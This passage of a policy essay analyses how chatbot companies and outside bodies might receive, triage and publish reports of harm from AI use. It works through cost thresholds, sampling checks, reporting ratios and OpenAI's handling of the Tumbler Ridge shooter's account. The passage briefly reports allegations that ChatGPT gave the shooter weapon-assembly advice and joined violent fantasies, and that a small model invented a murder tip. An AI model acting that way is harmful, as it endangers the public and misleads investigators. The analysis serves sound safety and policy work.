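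Philip is different because he may want to sue. If the company could make evidence unusable in court by including it in a report, it would have a reason to report everything damaging. A workable compromise would protect what staff write when they voluntarily report a near miss or analyse a failure, but still let courts see the conversation itself and the date Nora's complaint arrived. This may not reassure company lawyers much, since the conversation is often the most damaging part. But broader protection would help the company by withholding evidence from the person it may have harmed.

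### Passing the report on

Nora's report could involve a local mental health team for Philip, a consumer regulator for the product, and a second company if the chatbot runs on someone else's model. She can't be expected to know this, so whoever receives the report should pass it on, get confirmation that it arrived, and tell her who has it. If Philip seems to be in danger, the staff should give her a crisis number at once, without waiting for the review.

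People who see an oil spill or a railway accident can contact the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which generally sends the report to the right agency. Without such a center for cybersecurity incidents, the US has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates, according to Wei and Heim.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems that incident reports uncover, without new AI-specific powers. Legislators could then find gaps in the law by looking at the reports that no agency will accept.

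Referral to other companies is harder. In their New York memo, Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or uses a model, not only its developer. They also call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards for reports and their analysis, and strict rules on documenting conflicts of interest. Those rules would matter if, for instance, the expert who reviewed Philip's case also consulted for the chatbot's maker. The memo concerns New York's RAISE Act. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would partly override that law, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

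AI companies already share some information with each other, but not reports from people harmed by AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers security flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The industry body behind it, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are separate jobs that need separate mechanisms. That is a fair point, so nobody should expect the industry's sharing agreement to help Nora.

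Philip's chatbot may also have users in fifty countries. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents in October 2026. He wanted countries and companies to learn from one another's serious incidents. A single family's complaint would probably reach such a system only as part of a pattern.

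### Published totals

Britain's medicines regulator publishes Yellow Card reports for each drug, with the year, the severity, the type of person reporting, and the patient's age and sex. It also publishes guidance on the limits of the data. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* explains that a report does not prove that the drug caused the reaction, and that the number of reports has grown partly because more people know about the scheme.

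The totals also miss most reactions. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives an estimate that only about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of milder ones reach the scheme. If those figures are right, 20 serious reports and 20 mild ones might represent about 200 serious reactions and 500 to 1,000 mild ones. The scheme still has this problem after six decades, with doctors trained to use it, so a new channel for AI will probably have it too.

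A chatbot company should publish how it treats reports as well as how many it gets. Useful figures would include the share it rejected after examining them, the share it closed unread, the median time to a decision and the share of appeals that succeeded. A company that rejected 90% of reports might be doing a good job with a lot of weak complaints if it lost 2% of appeals, but not if it lost half. The outside body should publish the appeal figures, because the company has a reason to make its own record look good.

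### False reports and the cost of reading them

An open channel will attract false reports, duplicates and machine-generated text. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting AI agents file incident reports themselves, and acknowledges that this would require filters against floods of spurious reports. Anthropic's small model invented a murder tip, which shows that a machine can file a plausible false report without anyone intending it.

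Staff should check the facts in a report rather than reject it just because a machine wrote it, since Nora may ask a chatbot to help her describe the worst three months of her brother's life. The company can find out in minutes whether an account in Philip's name exists and whether anyone used it heavily in those months. Yellow Card staff could never check a bottle of pills this way. If the account doesn't exist, the report can wait while someone rings Nora for more details, as she may have the wrong email address.

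Duplicate reports can be useful. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents, about five per incident. If Philip's employer and his doctor also write in, staff should link the three accounts and keep them all, because each may contain details the others lack.

Reading reports properly costs money. A company that gets 10,000 reports a month and spends fifteen minutes on each needs 2,500 hours of work a month, or about 18 full-time staff. If 5% of the reports lead to an appeal and each appeal takes five hours, the outside body needs about 18 staff as well. A large chatbot company could easily pay for both teams, but a companion app company with four employees could not. Small companies might therefore have to pay into a shared service, with fees based on their number of users.

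The number of reports could also be much higher than 10,000, particularly if people use the channel to complain about slow answers and subscription prices. The Yellow Card scheme limits the number it receives by asking for only serious or unexpected reactions to established medicines. A chatbot company could apply this rule to familiar faults, but applying it to psychological harm would be risky because nobody yet knows which effects to expect.

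### Tested and untested features

| Feature | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A free account before categories | Patients wrote fuller descriptions than professionals on Yellow Cards | Partly tested; the study did not compare two kinds of form |
| Reports from relatives and bystanders | Patients' and representatives' reports added 508 signals | Tested in drug safety, for finding leads |
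| An "other" class that staff read | The reasoning of Sidhu and colleagues about ageing categories | Argued for |
| Logs saved on request | The recommendations of Ezell and colleagues | Argued for |
| A reply with reasons and a date | 60.8% of Yellow Card reporters wanted feedback | People want it; its effects are untested |
| A body outside the company | Two million ASRS reports, but only 23 railway companies in a similar system | Tested for staff admitting errors; only argued for as an appeal |
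| Onward referral | The National Response Center does it | In use; effect on outcomes unmeasured |
| Published totals | The British medicines regulator does it | In use; effect on outcomes unmeasured |

A large chatbot company could test some of these features cheaply. It could give half the people who open its reporting page a form that starts with an empty box and the other half a form that starts with a menu, then compare how many people finish and how many reports contain enough detail to investigate. It could test dated replies the same way, by comparing how many people in each group answer a follow-up question. Appeals would take longer to evaluate, and an outside body should do it instead of the company. That body could take a random sample of rejected reports, including those that were never appealed, and decide each one afresh without seeing the company's answer.

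## Deciding which reports are urgent

A company that receives 10,000 reports a month can't read them all on the day they arrive. Nora's report about her brother Philip, who believes that he and a chatbot can predict earthquakes, might arrive between a complaint about a wrong tax deadline and a warning that a user is planning to attack a school. None of the three has injured anyone yet, so whoever sorts them has to guess how each will turn out. The published scales are of limited help because they mostly describe harm that has already happened.

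### Three ways of grading harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides AI harm into tangible and intangible. Sidhu and colleagues explain that tangible harm must involve observable injury, loss or damage. The framework also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen. Philip's fear of the government is intangible, but the wages he has lost since he stopped going to work are tangible, so the label on his case could depend on whether Nora mentions his job. The split is useful for describing incidents, but it becomes dangerous if staff read "intangible" as "minor", because two years of terror could then be treated as less serious than a bruised knee.

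MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by cause and by subject. The causal labels record who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. The subject labels cover seven domains with 24 subdivisions. These labels would help a researcher find every privacy case, but a support desk would need another way to decide which privacy complaint to open first.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the case is out of scope. They immediately escalate a few kinds of event, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, without requiring proof of harm. For everything else, they group related incidents, choose a category of harm and rate its severity. They escalate a case if it reaches Level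 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) and spreads across borders. The last criteria cover irreversible damage and near misses.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued a lesser "alert" for two, and discarded three. Two of the five were hard to rate: the sexual images people made with Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and the psychological harm chatbots may do to users. Each reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, and the scale can't add categories together. An incident that left someone frightened, humiliated and unable to work would therefore score no higher than one that only frightened them.

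Both cases were still escalated, because the criteria let officials combine many small incidents and rate the total. It isn't clear how the total could be severe when the scale doesn't describe severe distress, so the result probably depended partly on the raters' judgement. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. The criteria are also meant for governments, so one family's complaint shouldn't be expected to meet them. But a company that used the scale for its own complaints would also lack a description of severe distress.

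### Waiting for an injury

In the 1990s, American police told some stalking victims to come back if the stalker confronted or threatened them offline. A support desk that ranked AI reports by death or injury would in effect be telling Nora to come back once someone was hurt. By the time Philip qualified as urgent, the best chance to help him would have passed. Other people would never qualify, however serious the harm, because it wasn't physical. Holly Jacobs, for example, had her nude photographs posted on more than 300 websites.

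AI laws already contain thresholds of this kind. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In their example, a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users meets neither threshold. The EU's AI Act includes "serious harm to a person's health", which could cover a mental breakdown, but developers have no agreed way to measure how serious one is.

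An injury threshold also depends on information that the company may not have. The company has the conversation and the hospital knows about the admission, but each may lack the other's information. Staff who wait for confirmed harm before treating a conversation as urgent may never receive that confirmation.

A law with penalties can reasonably count deaths and injuries, because they are hard to dispute and a company can be fairly sure whether it has broken the rule. A triage rule has a different purpose, so it shouldn't copy the legal threshold. Even legal duties can use other measures. The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, assess an IT failure in several ways, including whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. A chatbot company could similarly ask how many days of work someone has missed, how much he sleeps and whether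 he still sees his friends. Philip would do badly on the first two. Nobody seems to have tested whether such questions predict which cases get worse, so a company should treat the answers as a rough guide at first.

Some reports should skip the scoring. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country has to report even a single case of smallpox. A triage desk could keep a similar short list, including a child in immediate danger and a stated plan to kill someone, and have a person read any report that matches it at once.

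Gomez and colleagues also want severity ratings to take account of who is affected, because a reply that most people would laugh off could be dangerous to someone with psychosis. It is sensible to raise a report's priority because the person affected is vulnerable, but it would be a mistake to lower it because the person seems able to cope. One English officer assumed that a stalking victim could protect herself because she was a professional, and a vulnerability score could lead reviewers to make the same kind of assumption.

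### The cost of a needless review

Staff can decide which reports to examine by weighing the mistake of examining a trivial report, which wastes their time, against the mistake of skipping a serious one. Let C_fp (for "false positive") measure how bad the first mistake is, C_fn (for "false negative") measure how bad the second is, and p be the chance that the report is serious.

If staff examine the report, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_fp, since they waste their time only if it is trivial. If they skip it, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Examining it is the better choice when

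p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose missing a serious case is 50 times as bad as reviewing a trivial one. Staff should then review any report with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being serious, even one they think is 97% likely to be trivial. The officer who half-believes Marta's story about the chatbot in her name puts that chance at 50%, about 25 times the threshold, so his doubts don't justify sending her home.

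The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a miss. It rises to 9% if a miss costs 10 and falls to 0.2% if a miss costs 500. The person who sets these numbers usually doesn't bear both costs. A company pays for the review, while Philip and Nora bear most of the cost of a miss. If the company counts only its own risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity, it might put the cost of a miss at 4 and examine only reports with at least a 20% chance of being serious. This can happen even if no one on its staff is callous. A fine for ignoring reports raises the company's own cost of a miss, which brings its threshold closer to the one that would suit the public.

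The formula assumes that a review always reveals the truth and comes early enough to help. If a review prevents the damage only half the time, the expected damage it prevents falls from 50 to 25, and the threshold roughly doubles to 4%. The formula also ignores limits on staff. A team that can't examine every report above 2% should start with those where the chance of harm multiplied by its severity is greatest, and its manager should treat the unexamined reports as a reason to hire more people.

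It also makes sense to set a low bar for reading a report, a higher one for ringing the family and a higher one still for telling the authorities. Reading Philip's case needlessly wastes fifteen minutes, but sending police to his door needlessly could terrify him. If a needless visit counts as 10 units and a miss is still 50, the threshold for calling the police is 10/60, or about 17%.

### Eighty missed cases

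Large companies use software to screen reports first. Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 reports are serious. The software catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, so it flags 80 + 990 = 1,070 reports, of which 7.5% are serious. That is well above the 2% threshold, so every flagged report is worth examining, although a reviewer who finds that about twelve out of every thirteen are trivial may decide the software is useless. At fifteen minutes each, the flagged reports would take about 268 hours to examine, which is the work of two people. Reading all 10,000 reports would take 18 people.

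The software does much worse when the harm is new, because its makers had no examples to train it on. Suppose all 100 serious reports describe a new kind of harm and the software catches only 20% of them.

| | Familiar harm | New harm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports in the month | 100 | 100 |
| Serious reports flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Other reports flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Share of flagged reports that are serious | 7.5% | 2.0% |
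| Serious reports not flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Serious reports expected in a random check of 500 unflagged ones | 1.1 | 4.4 |

A manager who sees only the flagged reports will see fewer serious ones than before. He may conclude that the problem is shrinking and move staff elsewhere, even though missed cases have quadrupled. Police chiefs who saw few stalking cases in their annual figures could make the same mistake.

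The simplest protection is a random check. Each month someone carefully reads a random sample of 500 reports that the software did not flag, which takes about 125 hours. If the software is working as well as it does on familiar harms, the check should find about one serious case, and it will find four or more only about 3% of the time. Finding four is therefore a good reason to investigate. The check also gives a rough estimate of how many serious cases the software missed, since four in 500 suggests about 70 among all the unflagged reports.

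Applied mechanically, the review rule would forbid this check, because with the new harm an unflagged report has about a 0.9% chance of being serious, which is below 2%. But the check is useful beyond those 500 reports. If staff discover that the software misses a new kind of harm, they can correct it and catch most such cases in every later month.

One month's check can easily mislead. Even when the software is missing 80 cases, the check will find three or fewer about a third of the time, so staff should add up the results over several months. Rare harms are even harder to catch: if there were only ten serious cases of the new kind and the software missed eight, a check of 500 would find none of them in most months. Reviewers also have to recognize a harm that nobody has described yet, which is another reason to give them an "other" category and enough time to use it.

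Better software can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its old one while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, and reviewers would have much less distressing work to do.

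But people have been collecting and labelling such images for decades, and a national child protection centre helped OpenAI train and test the tool. Nobody has a comparable collection of conversations like Philip's. The comparison also doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the images neither tool flagged.

### How bad and how sure

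Severity and certainty need separate ratings. If staff combine them in one score, a probably false report of a planned murder could get the same priority as a certainly true report of a rude reply.

| Report | How bad if true | How sure | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger says a user plans to attack a school | Extremely | Not very | A person looks into it at once |
| Nora says Philip has become delusional | Very | Fairly | Ring Nora the same day |
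| A screenshot shows a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a library | Slightly | Almost certain | Correct it with the next batch of errors |
| A user says a chatbot insulted him but has no record of it | Slightly | Not very | Keep the report and watch for similar ones |

Staff deal with the first two by quickly finding out more. When they are uncertain about a report, they have reason to phone if the reported harm is severe and to wait if it is mild.

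Some incident researchers already record certainty separately. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme that labels the technical causes of AI failures and marks each label "known" or "potential". Gomez and colleagues attach a confidence level to whether AI was a cause. The answer matters a great deal to a court and to anyone counting AI incidents, but much less on the day a report arrives. If Philip has stopped sleeping and thinks the government is after him, he needs help whether the chatbot caused his illness or only agreed with his delusions, and staff can argue about the cause afterwards.

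### Joining reports and ranking them again

Helen's forty messages looked harmless to officers who each read only the latest. Software can prevent that mistake fairly cheaply by linking reports that involve the same victim, account or phone number, so that staff see a course of conduct instead of isolated events. Each new report should then change the urgency ranking of the whole series.

Suppose a single report of an odd message has a 1% chance of being part of something serious, and each further report about the same sender triples the odds. The chance rises to about 3% with the second report, which passes the 2% threshold, then to 8% with the third and 21% with the fourth. If staff treated each report as new, their estimate would stay at 1%. The tripling is invented, and a company would have to estimate the real figure from old cases. But the chance will rise with each report whenever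 repetition is a sign of danger.

Staff should count separate incidents, not the number of people reporting them. A victim may ask her friends to report the same account, as one did in the Michigan interviews, so fifteen reports may describe a single incident. New facts can also lower a report's rank, for instance if the messages turn out to be about picking up a child from school.

Reports can also belong together when the victims have never met. Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for grouping incidents with a common cause, such as a technical fault, an ability the models share or a similar setting. DORA already requires financial firms to group IT failures this way. Five families might each report that a relative has become deluded, and each report alone might look like an ordinary illness. If all five relatives fell ill within a month of the same chatbot update, someone should investigate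 the update, although five cases among millions of users could easily be chance.

A few harms are ongoing, with no starting point to report. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions", and cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. An alarm that went off whenever such users existed would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. This would catch a bad update quickly, but it could also make the existing level of harm seem acceptable simply because it was the baseline. A regulator should therefore set an upper limit as well as watch for sudden changes.

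### Five times the share of reports

An outside body that receives complaints about many chatbots will want to know whether one is worse than the others. It often can't calculate a rate of harm because it doesn't know how many people use each product. Drug safety analysts have the same problem, and one tool they use to find signals is the proportional reporting ratio, which they can calculate from the reports alone.

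Suppose the body has 1,000 reports about one companion app, 30 of which describe delusions. It has 10,000 reports about all other chatbots, 60 of which describe delusions. The shares are 3% and 0.6%, and the ratio is

(30 / 1,000) ÷ (60 / 10,000) = 5

The share of complaints that involve delusions is therefore five times as high for this app as for other chatbots. This doesn't mean the app is five times as dangerous, because it may attract people who are already ill, or its users may have little else to complain about. Small numbers can also produce large ratios. If the app had only 20 complaints and two involved delusions, the ratio would be about 17.

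Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a newspaper runs a long article about delusions among the app's users, and 60 more families recognize what happened to a relative and report it. The app now has 90 such reports out of 1,060, and the ratio jumps from 5 to 14 although nobody has changed the app. If the article had instead prompted 300 extra reports of delusions among users of the other chatbots, the share of those chatbots' reports that describe delusions would have risen to 3.5%. The ratio would then have fallen below 1, and the signal would have disappeared even though the app was just as harmful as before.

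Complaints about other subjects can hide a problem by lowering its share of all reports. If the app raises its price and 4,000 people use the channel to object, the 30 reports of delusions fall from 3% of 1,000 reports to 0.6% of 5,000, and the ratio falls to 1. Because a company could benefit from this by accident, analysts should exclude billing complaints before comparing products.

The 60 families who wrote in after the article may all have been telling the truth. Publicity makes the comparison between products less reliable, but it can bring the total closer to the real number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues make the related point that raw counts mix changes in reporting with changes in use and in harm. Recording when each harm began, as well as when the report arrived, is a partial remedy. If most of the new reports describe events from before the article, the article probably explains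 the surge, but if they describe events from the past fortnight, the product may have become worse. Either way, somebody should read the 30 original reports, which would take less than a day.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violent conversations. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but OpenAI did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account holder carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died and 27 were injured, according to The Standard.

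O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers had considered whether to refer the case to the police and "did not identify credible and imminent planning". In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post critical of the company, the law firm Edelson says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

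On OpenAI's account, this was a reasoned rejection, because people examined the danger and decided that it fell short of a standard. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits filed later dispute this. They allege that employees recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled them. OpenAI denies the allegation. If it is true, the decision may not have been based on the written threshold.

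The threshold is unclear. In O'Leary's letter, planning must be both credible and imminent, while the company statement quoted by The Standard refers to a "credible or imminent plan". A detailed plan with no date would meet the second standard but not the first. Both versions require a plan, but someone who is becoming dangerous may talk about violence for months without mentioning a target or a day. Police made a similar demand of stalking victims when they waited for an explicit threat.

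OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that a case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, which suggests that some of the change came before the shooting. If so, reviewing the accounts OpenAI had already banned for violence might have brought this one up again in time. The letter mentions no such review. Any organization that changes its threshold should rank its old cases again, starting with those that narrowly missed the old threshold.

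Banning the account did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed. A ban can make triage harder, because a company that only closes the account may lose track of the person it was worried about.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police, and DW published part of the apology. That month OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the current process. Software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation and look for patterns over time, and a smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone but worrying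 as part of a series.

At the end of October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause their accounts if this kept happening. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even when their questions seem harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September. Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that it also didn't break the total down by place or outcome. Without the outcomes, readers can't tell whether the referrals prevented attacks or sent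 police to the homes of harmless people, such as novelists.

The case also shows why staff should revisit judgements about cause. Gomez and colleagues included it among their ten test incidents but discarded it because they judged that ChatGPT had been a possible way of detecting the shooter and had not contributed to the attack. That was a fair reading of what the public knew in April. In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reported that the chatbot had given the shooter advice. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that it explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies. If these reports are right, the incident belongs among those in which an AI system may have contributed to deaths. Outsiders can't easily check them. British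 Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

### The privacy case against a lower threshold

Many Canadians concluded that OpenAI should have to tell the police sooner. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes note that OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's conversations several times in June 2025, and they want Canada to bring chatbots under its online harms law immediately. In June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

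Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues on michaelgeist.ca (2026) that making companies liable for what they fail to report would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch their users more closely. He told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them. His point is stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would not put in an email. OpenAI has argued more narrowly that a young person could be distressed if officers turned up unannounced.

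The formula for reviews helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that in June 2025 OpenAI had 1,000 accounts that looked as alarming as this one, and that one of their owners was going to attack someone. Referring them all would have sent the police to 999 people who would have hurt nobody. That is worth doing if a missed attack is at least 999 times as bad as a needless visit, and eight deaths probably are. But if visits would prevent only one in ten such attacks, an attack has to be nearly 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit. The 1,000 is invented. The killer's account is now well known, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others looked like it, and the conclusion depends heavily on that number.

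A needless visit distresses the person visited, and it can also harm other users who hear about it. Some who have violent or suicidal thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot that might have steered them towards help. This is probably the best argument against a low threshold, though nobody seems to have measured how many people would stop confiding.

The design of the penalty could make things worse. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece, warns that fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue and unclear duties would push companies to disclose more and more conversations to the police. The formula supports this worry, because a company that is fined heavily for a missed attack but faces no penalty for a needless referral has a C_fp close to zero, and therefore a threshold close to zero. Platforms face much the same incentive under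 the Take It Down Act. A law would also need to discourage careless referrals, for instance by requiring a company to publish how many proved needless. Canada's privacy commissioner has asked for protection from imminent harm with "appropriate thresholds", as Global News reported, but that doesn't settle the difficult question of where to set them.

OpenAI could examine more accounts without referring more of them to the police. Reviewing an account again a month later, searching for the user's other accounts and calling an outside clinician all intrude on the user much less than a police visit, so a lower threshold is justified for each. OpenAI also said in April that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify if they might need support. That might help Philip if he had named Nora before he became ill. It is less likely to help with someone planning a massacre,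 who has good reason not to name anyone.

OpenAI plans to publish its first regular safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The total number of referrals to the police will be less useful than the number of accounts reviewers examined and decided not to refer, and the number of referrals the police thought worth pursuing. An outside body could then take a random sample of the accounts that just missed the threshold and find out, as far as privacy law allows, what happened to their owners.
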